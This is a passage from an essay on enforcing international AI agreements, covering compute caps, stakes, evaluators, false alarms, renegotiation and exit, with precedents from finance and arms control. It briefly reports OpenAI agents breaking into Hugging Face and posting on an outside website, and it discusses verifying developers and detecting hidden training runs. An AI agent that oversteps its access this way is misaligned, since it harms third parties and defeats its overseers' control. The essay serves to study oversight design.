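4. Hovnanian agreed to skip the next interest payment on those notes. The payment was $1.04 million, just above the $1 million that standard contracts required for a default.

Mondaq's *Unconventional CDS Credit Events* notes that the terms of Hovnanian's new bonds forbade it to make the interest payment. The court's order in *Solus Alternative Asset Management LP v. GSO Capital Partners L.P. et al* (2018) records that the company had enough money to pay and would keep paying the other holders of the same notes. Only Hovnanian's own affiliate would have gone unpaid.

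The deal could also have increased the payout. A credit default swap pays the difference between the face value and the market price of the borrower's cheapest eligible bond. On $300 million of protection, GSO would collect $30 million if that bond traded at 90 cents on the dollar. Hovnanian was issuing new long-term bonds at a very low interest rate, and if one of those traded at 40 cents, GSO would collect $180 million.

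Solus, a hedge fund that had sold some of the protection, asked a court to stop the deal. Kramer Levin's *CDS Market Integrity After Hovnanian* reports that the court declined. Robert Pickel, a former head of ISDA, warned that if such defaults spread, nobody would be able to price the contracts (IFR's *Investors cry foul over Blackstone's CDS fraud*). K&L Gates' *By Indirections Find Directions Out* (2018) compares the problem to insuring buildings whose owners may destroy them to collect. ISDA's board objected in April, and the American derivatives regulator also intervened. Hovnanian skipped the payment on May 1 but made it before the grace period ended, and GSO and Solus settled.

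ISDA changed its standard definitions in 2019, and the market adopted the change in January 2020. A missed payment no longer counts as a default if it neither results from nor causes a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or finances. The new test would have defeated GSO's plan, but it is harder to apply because it requires a judgment about why a company missed a payment, which is harder to see than whether it did.

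If an AI agreement lets all the other members resume training once any member exceeds the compute limit, a leading developer could escape by paying a small member to exceed it. The small member would lose only a small stake, and the leader would be free without having exceeded the limit itself. The agreement should release the others only if the breach brings a member close to the most capable models. It should also deny release to any party that helped arrange the breach, and let the panel demand the contracts and payment records that would prove such help.

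### The Polymarket vote on Ukraine's minerals

On Polymarket, a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. In March 2025 they bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. Polymarket relied on a separate system called UMA to settle the question. Anyone could propose an answer by posting a $750 bond, and anyone could challenge it. If somebody did, the holders of UMA's digital tokens voted (Cryptonewz, 2025).

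Between March 24 and 25, the price of a "yes" share rose from 9 cents to $1, although the two governments had announced no agreement. Someone who bought $9,000 of shares at 9 cents would have collected $100,000. The governments signed a deal on April 30, a month after the bet's deadline.

Many traders suspected that a large token holder had manipulated the vote. Cointelegraph's *Polymarket faces scrutiny over $7M Ukraine mineral deal bet* quotes a user called Tenadome who disagreed. According to Tenadome, the voters were the same large holders who decide every dispute, had ties to UMA's team, and did not trade on Polymarket. Tenadome said they ignored a clarification of the question to earn their rewards and avoid a penalty. UMA takes some tokens from voters in the minority, so voters have an incentive to vote as they expect the others to, even if the others are wrong.

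If Tenadome's version is right, the voters committed no fraud, but the system is hardly more reliable, because it produced a false answer without anyone having to corrupt it. Polymarket refused to refund the bettors who lost.

In August 2025, UMA's token holders began allowing only an approved list of experienced users and staff to propose answers to Polymarket's questions. This should reduce careless proposals, but the token holders still decide disputed questions. In December they were voting again, on a $59 million market about whether Polymarket's own American platform had gone live (Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025)). The company had opened the platform to a few testers, and the traders had never agreed on whether that counted as going live.

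The weakness matters more as the stakes grow. A judge whose votes can be bought is safe only while a majority of them costs more than the verdict is worth, and a verdict over a $41.7 billion stake would be worth a great deal. The panel in an AI agreement should have named members with no financial interest in the parties, and should have to publish reasons that outsiders can compare with the agreement's text.

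### Embedded evaluators as finders of fact

The embedded evaluators to whom Amodei promised employee-like access are the closest thing to a technical agency for AI companies. Whether a rival should trust their findings depends on who pays them, what they may publish and who can remove them.

In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic will fund the work directly, and that no customer uses its coding tool Claude Code on a larger scale than Accenture. Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding but says neither exists yet. Its own standard, set out in *An update on independent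 evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), is that evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but it has a wider business relationship with Anthropic to protect.

METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic admitted in October, has other sources of money. Its *Updates* record about $71 million in commitments raised over six months. But the companies METR evaluates also give it access and free use of models, and a company could punish a critical report by withdrawing either. For a binding agreement, the developers could pay five years of fees into a common fund at signing, and the resolution authority could choose the evaluators.

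METR's first large assessment under the new access shows the limits on publication. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could remove any non-public information, while METR could disclose the removal and say whether the missing material mattered. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster. This is still an improvement on METR's early work with AI companies. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explains that METR did that work under confidentiality agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it had found.

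The missing evidence would matter a great deal in a dispute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic had publicly put the speedup in its research at less than a factor of two, but considered a higher figure plausible in its private report. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. It later judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times would not have surprised it. If an agreement had set a limit of two, these findings could not have shown whether Anthropic had broken it. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A rival will not accept losing billions on evidence that nobody else has seen, so the panel, at least, must be able to read the full report in private.

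Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic doubt about asking evaluators to verify or audit anything yet. Companies do not make standardized safety claims that anyone can cleanly prove or disprove, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. This is a strong objection to a promise to "develop AI safely", but a much weaker one to a compute limit, where the evaluator has to establish how many operations a run used.

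Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small and too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many of those staff. The problem of revocable authority is easier to fix. A contract could appoint evaluators for a fixed term, let only the panel dismiss them, and treat a refusal of access as a breach in its own right.

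A developer can also weaken an inquiry by narrowing it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate. A letter to the company from Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the operation. Other researchers then found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. An agreement should let the evaluators choose the period and systems they examine, and require the developer to take any objection to the panel.

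### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need employees who will talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) includes both sides' accounts.

OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and it denied that the dismissals were about "safety concerns or speaking out". It did not identify the information.

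The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. The researchers' letter said that he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety, and urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

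Both accounts may be partly true, because an employee whose job requires sharing some information with an evaluator can still share too much. Outsiders can't tell what happened without seeing the messages and the policy. OpenAI investigated the alleged breach, judged it and imposed the penalty, whereas a sound agreement would assign these jobs to different parties.

Even a justified dismissal can frighten other people who have something to report. In the earlier example, 50 people know of a secret training run, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a year. If fear of dismissal halved each person's chance, the chance of at least one report that year would fall from 64% to 40%.

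An agreement could protect staff who talk to evaluators without excusing every leak. It would name the evaluators and list what staff may tell them without asking permission, including anything about a suspected breach. If a developer thought an employee had gone further, it could suspend that person's access to secrets immediately but would need a ruling from an outside reviewer before dismissing them. The developer would also need to trust the evaluators to keep its secrets, so the evaluators should also post a stake, which they would lose if they leaked them.

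### False alarms and a second check

Honest evaluators make mistakes too, and small error rates add up over a long agreement. Suppose inspectors check a developer every month for five years, and each check has a 1% chance of wrongly accusing it. An honest developer would have a 45% chance of being falsely accused at least once in those 60 checks (1 − 0.99⁶⁰). With six honest developers and 360 checks, the chance of at least one false accusation rises to 97%.

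Some current detectors would do much worse. The power detector described earlier, with one false alarm every 8.8 hours, would raise about 80 a month.

Most first alarms will be false if cheating is rare. Suppose a developer has a 0.5% chance of cheating in any given month, and a check catches cheating 60% of the time. The chance of a true alarm that month is then 0.3%. If the chance of a false alarm is about 1%, only 23% of alarms will be true.

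The remedy is to have a second team check each alarm by a different method before anyone rules on it. If the first team relied on power readings, the second could re-run the logged work and interview staff. Suppose the second team confirms 5% of false alarms and 90% of true ones. The monthly chance of a false accusation then falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the chance over five years falls to 3%. Of the alarms the second team confirms, 84% are real.

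| Procedure | Honest developer wrongly accused within five years | Chance that a check catches cheating | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 45% | 60% | None |
| Two independent checks | 3% | 54% | One month |
| Three independent checks | 0.15% | 49% | Two months |
| Two checks, when half of all false alarms come from a fault that misleads both | 27% | 54% | One month |

As the last row shows, two checks are not necessarily independent just because two organizations carry them out. If both organizations rely on the same faulty log, the second will confirm the first's mistake.

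If every accusation cost the developer its whole $41.7 billion stake, an honest developer would expect to lose $18.9 billion over five years with one check and $1.2 billion with two independent checks. Few developers would sign with only one check. Adding the second lets more cheats escape, so the stake needed to deter cheating for a $20 billion gain rises from $41.7 billion to $46.3 billion, but that seems a reasonable price.

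The delay may be more serious. In the earlier example with a breakout time of ten months, monthly checks would cut the time for detection, ruling and response from eight months to six. That leaves four months to spare, or three if confirmation takes a month.

One way around this is to attach different consequences to the two stages. The first alarm would stop the suspected job at once, but the stake would stay in escrow until the second team had confirmed the breach and the panel had ruled. An honest developer can expect 0.6 false alarms in five years, so if each one stopped a job for a month, the developer would lose an average of about 18 days of work on the suspected jobs over that period. The order to stop should cover only the suspected chips and lapse after a month unless the second team confirms the alarm. If the developer keeps that team out, the order should stay in force until the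 team is let in.

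## Changing the terms or leaving

A panel can only enforce the terms the parties wrote, and those terms may no longer make sense by the time it rules. After three years, a fixed compute limit might permit models the parties meant to ban, or forbid work that everyone now thinks is harmless. If nobody can change the limit, one side will eventually leave. But if the limit is easy to change, a developer that wants to race can ask for a higher one, and its stake won't deter it from racing.

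Some changes do little harm. Buffett and Protégé moved their stakes from bonds into shares without changing the test for winning. Changes to the limit, the penalty or the end date are more dangerous, because a party may want them for the same reason it would want to cheat.

### Why the victim may forgive a breach

In the repeated game described earlier, each developer keeps pausing because its rival would answer a breach by racing forever. Pausing together is worth 3 a year to each developer, and racing together is worth 1. Suppose one developer cheats, earns 5 that year, and then proposes that both go back to pausing. Even an angry victim would gain 2 a year by agreeing. If the cheating developer can foresee this, the threat won't deter it, because it expects to earn 5 once and 3 in every later year, instead of 3 every year.

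Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, ask which threats remain credible when the players can renegotiate. They call a plan weakly renegotiation-proof if no future it can lead to is worse for both players than another future it can lead to. A plan to pause that relies on the threat of permanent racing fails this test, because the plan also includes permanent pausing, which both players prefer.

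One proposed solution is to choose a punishment that the victim wants to carry out. After a breach, the side that cheated must pause for a year while the victim races, and then both pause again.

| | Cheat's payoff | Victim's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the breach | 5 | 0 |
| Year of punishment | 0 | 5 |
| Every later year | 3 | 3 |

The victim now has no reason to forgive, since skipping the punishment would reduce its payoff that year from 5 to 3. With a discount factor δ, keeping the promise is worth 3 + 3δ over the first two years and cheating is worth 5, so the promise holds if δ is at least 2/3. The cheater must also prefer its punishment to racing on. Racing on would earn it 1 now but delay its return to a payoff of 3 by a year, so it accepts the punishment if 3δ ≥ 1.

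The threat of permanent racing needed a discount factor of only 0.5, so ruling out forgiveness makes cooperation harder. At the effective factor of 0.72 used earlier, the pause barely holds. If racing alone is worth 10 instead of 5, the pause fails, because even three years of punishment would be too little to deter cheating, and a cheater facing four years would rather keep racing.

Farrell and Maskin show that sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome of a prisoner's dilemma that gives each of them more than it could secure alone. *A Note on Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Guenther, Kuzmics and Salomon, 2018) repairs a faulty step in one of their proofs, using slightly more demanding conditions. In other games, players can sustain fewer outcomes. When two firms compete by undercutting each other's prices, an agreement to share the full monopoly profit is renegotiation-proof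 only if each firm gets at least almost a third of it. A very lopsided AI agreement may be similarly vulnerable to renegotiation.

Letting the injured developer race for a year would work against the purpose of an agreement meant to prevent racing, and could endanger everyone. Compensating that developer from the cheat's stake is safer, but large payments to a rival reward false accusations, so most of a forfeited stake should go to a neutral recipient. This brings back the forgiveness problem, because a developer about to lose $41.7 billion to a charity could offer its rival $5 billion to drop the complaint, and both would be better off. The two developers should therefore not be able to waive the payment without the recipient's consent. The recipient would have little reason to accept less than the full sum.

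### Hold-up

Renegotiation can also hurt a party that has done nothing wrong. Suppose an agreement is worth $15 billion to China, but China must first spend $10 billion moving its chips into monitored data centers. It expects to come out $5 billion ahead. Once it has spent the money, the United States threatens to leave unless China also gives up something worth $8 billion. China can refuse and lose $10 billion, or accept and lose $3 billion. Economists call this hold-up, and a government that saw it coming would not sign the agreement.

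Exchanging concessions in small steps limits the damage. If China spends the $10 billion in ten stages and receives something in return after each, it never has more than $1 billion at risk. The agreement can also restrict requests for new terms to fixed dates and keep the old terms in force until both sides accept a change. These rules don't help much if the United States can leave without penalty, so a party that leaves because its demand was rejected should lose some of its stake.

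### How treaties stay flexible

States have a lot of practice negotiating terms for ending or leaving agreements. For *The Continent of International Law* (2016), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos studied a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. The typical agreement has a fixed term and a withdrawal clause, but no escape clause that would let a state suspend its duties while remaining a member. More than 80% of the economic agreements have a fixed term, compared with just over half of the environmental ones.

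Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that a fixed term can make a promise credible. When uncertainty is high, for example because a shock could greatly change who gains from cooperating, a state may be able to keep a promise for five years that it would break if bound for fifty. About 60% of the 234 agreements in the sample faced high uncertainty, and fixed terms were more common among them, which supports this explanation.

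One of Koremenos's examples is the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which raised and stabilized the price of coffee by giving each exporter a quota. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African countries with growing harvests wanted room to expand. Both sides were able to sign because the agreement had a limited term. The members changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% to 30.8%. The United States and China would probably have a similar argument over shares of computing power.

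Fixed terms also seem to speed up bargaining. Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015), in *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, found that agreements without a fixed term took twice as long to negotiate. *Uncertainty, Context, and the Duration of International Agreements* argues that existing laws and institutions, as well as uncertainty, affect how long states bind themselves.

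A fixed-term promise is weakest near its end. The parties can avoid this by renewing early. If they sign for two years and decide every year whether to add another, they always have at least a year left while they keep renewing, and a refusal to renew works like a year's notice. They should also allow enough renewals, unlike New START, which allowed only one extension.

| Tool | When it fits | Main danger |
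|---|---|---|
| Fixed term with renewal | Nobody knows who will gain most in a few years | Cheating, or hard bargaining, as the term runs out |
| Scheduled review | Tests and definitions become outdated | One side uses the review to reopen everything |
| Adjustment by formula | A quantity drifts in a known direction | The formula's data become wrong or disappear |
| Escape clause with a price | A party faces a short emergency | The wrong price |
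| Notice period | The others need time to prepare | The departing party prepares too |
| Staged exit | A sudden departure would be dangerous | The departing party skips the later stages |

An agreement can use several of these methods at once. A compute limit might fall by formula each year, like the indexed caps described earlier, while a yearly review updates the tests. Many treaties put technical details in annexes that are easier to amend than the main text. In an AI agreement, neutral evaluators could replace an outdated test in an annex, but raising the compute limit would need every party's consent.

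### Putting a price on escape

A government that wants to keep an agreement may be unable to in some years. Trade agreements usually include an escape clause for this. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, model two countries that have promised low tariffs, where domestic pressure for protection rises and falls unpredictably. A country under heavy pressure may raise its tariffs for a while if it accepts a penalty, and then return to the agreement without facing retaliation.

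The price of suspending a duty matters a great deal. Suppose that staying in a pause agreement is worth $30 billion to a developer, and that suspending its duty for a year would gain it $5 billion in an ordinary year, $20 billion in a hard one and $60 billion in an extreme one.

| Price of escape | Ordinary year | Hard year | Extreme year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | Escapes | Escapes | Escapes |
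| $10 billion | Pauses | Escapes | Escapes |
| $40 billion | Pauses | Pauses | Leaves for good |

If using the escape clause costs $2 billion, the developer never pauses, and if it costs $40 billion, the agreement collapses in the first extreme year. The agreement survives at the middle price. Rosendorff and Milner find that, with the right price, an escape clause leaves both countries at least as well off as they would be without one. The payment is also self-enforcing, because a country that wants to stay in the agreement has to pay openly. The central body only needs to report whether it paid.

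Under world trade rules, a country that uses the main escape clause must compensate the exporters it harms or accept equivalent retaliation. The American version also requires an investigation. Industries brought 92 cases between 1975 and 1990, but only 13 industries won protection.

Escape clauses are harder to design for AI than for trade, because a government can remove a tariff but a developer can't unlearn what it discovers in a year of racing. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, had no escape clause. An AI agreement should probably let a party escape only from duties it can later resume without lasting harm to the others, such as topping up its stake each quarter. It might also permit one monitored training run above the limit for an urgent defensive purpose, if the other parties get the same allowance.

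### When the measure disappears

A formula can fail because nobody publishes the number it depends on. LIBOR, the London interbank offered rate, was an estimate of what large banks paid to borrow from each other, and it determined payments on about $200 trillion of contracts in dollars alone. After 2008 banks made few such loans, so they based the rate largely on judgment, and investigators found that traders had rigged it. In 2017 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced that after 2021 it would no longer press banks to supply figures for the rate.

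The older standard terms for derivatives told the parties to ask several banks for quotes if LIBOR was missing. That might have worked for a day, but not once the whole rate had gone. In October 2020 ISDA published a better fallback, which thousands of firms added to their existing contracts by signing a single protocol. It had three parts:

1. **Trigger.** LIBOR's publisher or regulator announces that the rate will end or no longer represents its market. The parties to a contract don't have to agree that this has happened.
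2. **Replacement.** Dollar contracts switch to SOFR, a rate based on overnight loans secured by US government bonds.
3. **Adjustment.** The contract adds the median gap between the two rates over the previous five years.

The adjustment keeps either side from gaining money from the switch. For three-month dollar LIBOR it was about 0.26 percentage points, so leaving it out of a $100 million contract would have cost the firm receiving interest about $260,000 a year. The FCA's announcement in March 2021 fixed the adjustments, and the main dollar rates ended in June 2023, so firms had more than two years to prepare.

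Many loans and bonds tied to LIBOR had no workable fallback for when the rate ended. Congress passed a law to supply one, and the FCA kept a synthetic version of LIBOR going until September 2024. Two rival states could not count on a legislature to fill such a gap in their agreement.

The measure used in an AI agreement could disappear if its evaluator closes, or become useless if models reach the top score. The parties should name a substitute at signing and have evaluators record both measures from the start. A neutral evaluator should be able to declare the old measure unfit before it fails completely. Converting limits from one measure to the other will be rougher than it was for LIBOR, because results from two tests of AI ability can diverge in ways that two interest rates rarely do. If the evidence is unclear, the limit on the substitute measure should err on the strict side until the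 next review.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 deal with Iran had measurable limits, inspections, an automatic penalty and expiry dates, so it tests many of these ideas together. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union. They wanted Iran to need at least a year to make enough material for one bomb, up from two or three months, and they turned that breakout time into limits that inspectors could check:

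- Iran would enrich uranium with about 5,000 centrifuges for ten years. It had installed about 19,000.
- It would enrich to no more than 3.67% for 15 years. A bomb needs about 90%.
- It would keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium for 15 years, after holding many tons.

The IAEA monitored the enrichment plants continuously. It also watched uranium mines and centrifuge workshops, so Iran would have needed a whole secret supply chain to build a secret plant. If Iran refused to open a suspected site, five of the eight members of the deal's joint commission could require access, and the process could take no more than 24 days. Iran shipped out about 11 tons of enriched uranium and dismantled most of its centrifuges. In January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed these steps, the other parties lifted most of their nuclear-related sanctions.

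The main penalty was a snapback, which returns automatically unless someone decides to stop it:

1. A party complains to the joint commission, which has 15 days to settle the matter.
2. Foreign ministers get another 15 days. An advisory board can give a non-binding opinion in the same period.
3. The commission has five days to consider that opinion.
4. If the complaint concerns a serious breach and remains unsettled, the party can notify the UN Security Council.
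5. The Council has 30 days to pass a resolution keeping the old sanctions off.
6. If it passes none, the sanctions return.

The whole process took about 65 days, which fit easily within a one-year breakout time. Russia or China could normally veto new sanctions on Iran, but under this process the Security Council had to vote to keep sanctions off, and the United States, Britain or France could veto that.

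The United States left the Iran deal first. President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping within the limits. Trump objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles. The complaint about expiry had some merit, since President Obama had acknowledged that breakout time would shrink almost to zero after about 13 years. Two weeks after withdrawing, the United States issued 12 demands, including an end to all enrichment. These demands looked a lot like hold-up, because Iran had already given up most of its uranium.

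The Iran nuclear deal had no penalty for American withdrawal. Its snapback provision could reimpose sanctions only on Iran, and the United States had put up nothing that it would forfeit by leaving. European governments stayed in but could not shield their companies from American sanctions. Iran's only real remedy was to stop complying too. It waited a year, then exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment level in July 2019. In 2021 it ended the extra inspections and began enriching uranium to 60%. By 2023 an American official estimated that Iran could produce enough material for one bomb in about 12 days.

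The United States tried to trigger the snapback of UN sanctions under the Iran nuclear deal in August 2020. Thirteen of the Security Council's 15 members objected, mainly because the United States had already left the deal. An agreement should state which rights a party loses by leaving, and this one didn't do so clearly enough.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. On August 28, Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback. Their right to use it would have expired on October 18, which left them little reason to wait. A resolution to keep the sanctions off and a proposal by China and Russia for a six-month delay each won four of the nine votes needed. The sanctions returned on September 27, New York time.

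The snapback worked legally as its designers intended, since two permanent members opposed it and couldn't stop it. But Kossaify (2026), in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*, reports that China and Russia reject the legitimacy of the committee overseeing the sanctions and have in effect blocked its work. By October 2026 the United States was seeking a new body to monitor the sanctions, according to Massoud (2026), in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*.

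The snapback did not restore inspections either. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that the IAEA had still not regained access to key sites, some of which were attacked again in a war that began in February 2026. In September the agency's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) describes Council action as unlikely, because Russia and China voted against the report and can veto any response. Iran says it will accept inspections only as part of a wider agreement.

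The snapback penalty is also hard to reverse. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June 2026 that ended more than three months of fighting and opened 60 days of talks. According to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026), the economic relief Iran wanted depended partly on a deeply divided Security Council. A snapback therefore also needs a procedure for lifting the penalty, such as automatic suspension once inspectors certify that the breach has ended.

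The limits and inspections worked while the parties followed them. Iran stayed about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, and the world could see when that changed. The deal collapsed because the United States, its most powerful member, could leave at once without forfeiting a stake. A stake would have made leaving more expensive, but Congress probably wouldn't have approved one large enough to keep Trump in.

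The size of the penalty was also a problem. The snapback restored all the UN sanctions or none, and Iran had said it would treat their return as grounds to stop complying. European governments hoping to save the deal therefore did not trigger the snapback until six years after Iran first exceeded the deal's limits. Smaller penalties for smaller breaches would have given them a response they could use in 2019.

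### How far AI moves in six months

The INF Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three. The Paris climate agreement imposed a longer delay, making members wait three years before they could give a year's notice. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the withdrawal could not take effect until November 4, 2020, the day after he lost the election, and his successor then rejoined the agreement. Helfer's *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit* (2019) cites Koremenos's finding that notice periods tend to be longer in treaties whose members have an incentive to cheat.

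Six months is a long time in AI. The table uses growth rates given earlier.

| Measure | Change in six months |
|---|---|
| Length of task that models can complete, doubling every 3.5 months | 3.3 times as long |
| Training efficiency, tripling each year | 1.7 times as high |
| Gain from cheating, growing 2.5-fold each year | 1.6 times as large |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss, falling by 0.156 a year | Down 0.078, more than the gap between 0.76 and 0.70 |

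A working pause would slow these changes. A party that has given notice must still obey the limits for six months, but it can use that time to collect data, test methods in small experiments and prepare a large run for when the limits no longer apply to it.

A state that has left can also use every chip it owns. The earlier breakout time of ten months assumed that a cheat had to rely on hidden chips. At the chip speed used earlier, a state with a million chips could in theory reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 28 hours. Even if the real run took several weeks, the other parties would get nearly all their warning from the notice period.

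A staged exit would give the other parties more time. Suppose the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP when a party gives notice. It could rise to 10²⁵ after six months and 10²⁶ after a year, and disappear after 18 months, with inspectors present throughout. The higher limits would apply to everyone, so the departing party would not be the only one allowed to train larger models. The other parties would have a year before anyone could lawfully train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, though more efficient training methods would reduce that margin somewhat.

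### What a departing party should leave behind

North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003. Three years later it tested a bomb, having made plutonium in a reactor it had operated while a member. Helfer notes that under the general law of treaties, a state's duties to perform a treaty end when its withdrawal takes effect, unless the treaty says otherwise. An AI agreement therefore has to spell out which duties continue after a member withdraws.

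The escrow holder's waiting period for undiscovered breaches should start only when the last stage of the exit ends. If that period is two years, a party that completes an 18-month exit would get its money back three and a half years after giving notice. This gives it a reason to follow each stage instead of racing on the first day, although a state that expects a decisive lead may not care about the money.

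The departing party should also give the inspection agency copies of its compute logs and sealed records. Otherwise it could withdraw just before an inspection and take the evidence with it. Chips it housed abroad as collateral should stay there until the exit is complete, and any special access to chip supplies it gained under the agreement should end as soon as it gives notice.

A developer that leaves the agreement can delete the safety research it received from a rival, but its staff will remember what they read. Its duty to keep that research secret should therefore continue after it leaves. Many investment treaties set a precedent by protecting existing investments for 10 to 20 years after a state withdraws. The parties should also wait to share their most sensitive research until each has built up a record of compliance.

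Once the panel has confirmed a serious breach, the injured party should be free to leave without notice and take its stake with it. An accusation alone shouldn't be enough, or any developer that wanted to race could accuse a rival and leave. Members should also be free to leave on these terms if a company or state outside the agreement overtakes them, but only after evaluators confirm that the outsider has passed the limit. Arms control treaties, by contrast, usually let each state decide for itself whether "extraordinary events" justify leaving.

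## A worked agreement and five tests of it

The agreement below is an illustration. Its three companies are invented, and no government has proposed its terms. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the verification and enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements. It leaves open what should happen after inspectors find a violation and how the parties would settle a dispute, both of which a worked example has to specify.

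Alder is the leading American developer, with revenue of $70 billion a year. Birch is a smaller American rival, and Cedar is Chinese. They promise that for three years they will cap their largest training run and pass shared evaluations before going further. The American and Chinese governments act as guarantors.

| Term | What the parties agree | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Alder, Birch and Cedar, their subsidiaries, and anyone who buys their models or chips | A developer can't escape by selling its assets |
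| Guarantors | Each government authorizes the pact by law, admits inspectors, and covers any stake payment its own developers miss | Companies can't safely make this pact under antitrust law, or open sites by themselves |
| Measured quantity | The largest training run, capped at 10²⁶ FLOP in year one, counting earlier versions of the model and generated data | Inspectors can measure it before a dangerous model exists |
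| Shared evaluations | The cap falls by two thirds on each anniversary unless the newest models of all three developers have passed | Better training methods would loosen a fixed cap |
| Checks | A chip register, resident inspectors, power meters, re-runs of logged work, a reporting channel for staff, and a second team to confirm any alarm | Each method covers gaps in the others |
| Stake | $42 billion from each developer at signing, $63 billion from month 12 and $95 billion from month 24 | It grows by half each year, as the developers expect their revenue to |
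| Holder | The central bank of a neutral country, which may buy only the bonds of governments outside the agreement | Neither guarantor can freeze the money |
| Judge | A panel of five, chosen before signing, with substitutes and a month to rule | Nobody can stall by blocking an appointment |
| Forfeits | The whole stake for a run above the cap, and 5% for lesser breaches. The cap still applies, and the developer must post a new stake | A forfeit should not buy the right to race |
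| Recipients | Rivals share 5% of any forfeit, and a disaster relief fund gets the rest | Rivals gain little from a false accusation |
| Accusations | The accuser deposits $100 million, which pays the accused party's losses if the panel finds the accusation reckless | Careless accusations become expensive |
| Outsiders | If a non-member exceeds the cap, it rises to that level for all three once evaluators confirm | Members won't stay if outsiders overtake them |
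| Review dates | Months 12 and 24 | Tests and training methods age within a year |
| Exit | Six months' notice, or none once the panel confirms another member's serious breach. The holder keeps a leaver's stake for one more year | Inspectors need time to find a run that began before the exit |

### Choosing the cap and the guarantors

Four of the eight proposals set a training cap, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The illustration uses 10²⁶ because a stricter cap would be much harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find a data center with the equivalent of about 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 chips uses the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a shipping container. At the chip speed used earlier, 10,000 hidden chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours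 but need nearly four months to reach 10²⁶.

The looser cap has drawbacks. The largest known training run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, but developers have built leading models with less than 10²⁶, so in its first year the cap would mainly stop the next jump in scale. The cap also becomes harder to police as it falls, because the same hidden chips would reach the year-two cap of 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 39 days and the year-three cap of 1.1 × 10²⁵ in 13 days.

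A single cap also affects the developers unequally. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a report on a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia that has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest data center, which is in Tennessee. A run that took a week in Tennessee would take about 14 weeks in Inner Mongolia. If Alder and Cedar differ this much, Alder gives up more by accepting the cap.

The two governments are far from guaranteeing anything like this. At their September summit, they extended a trade truce by only two months (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). In November, Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of major military AI decisions, but neither side explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

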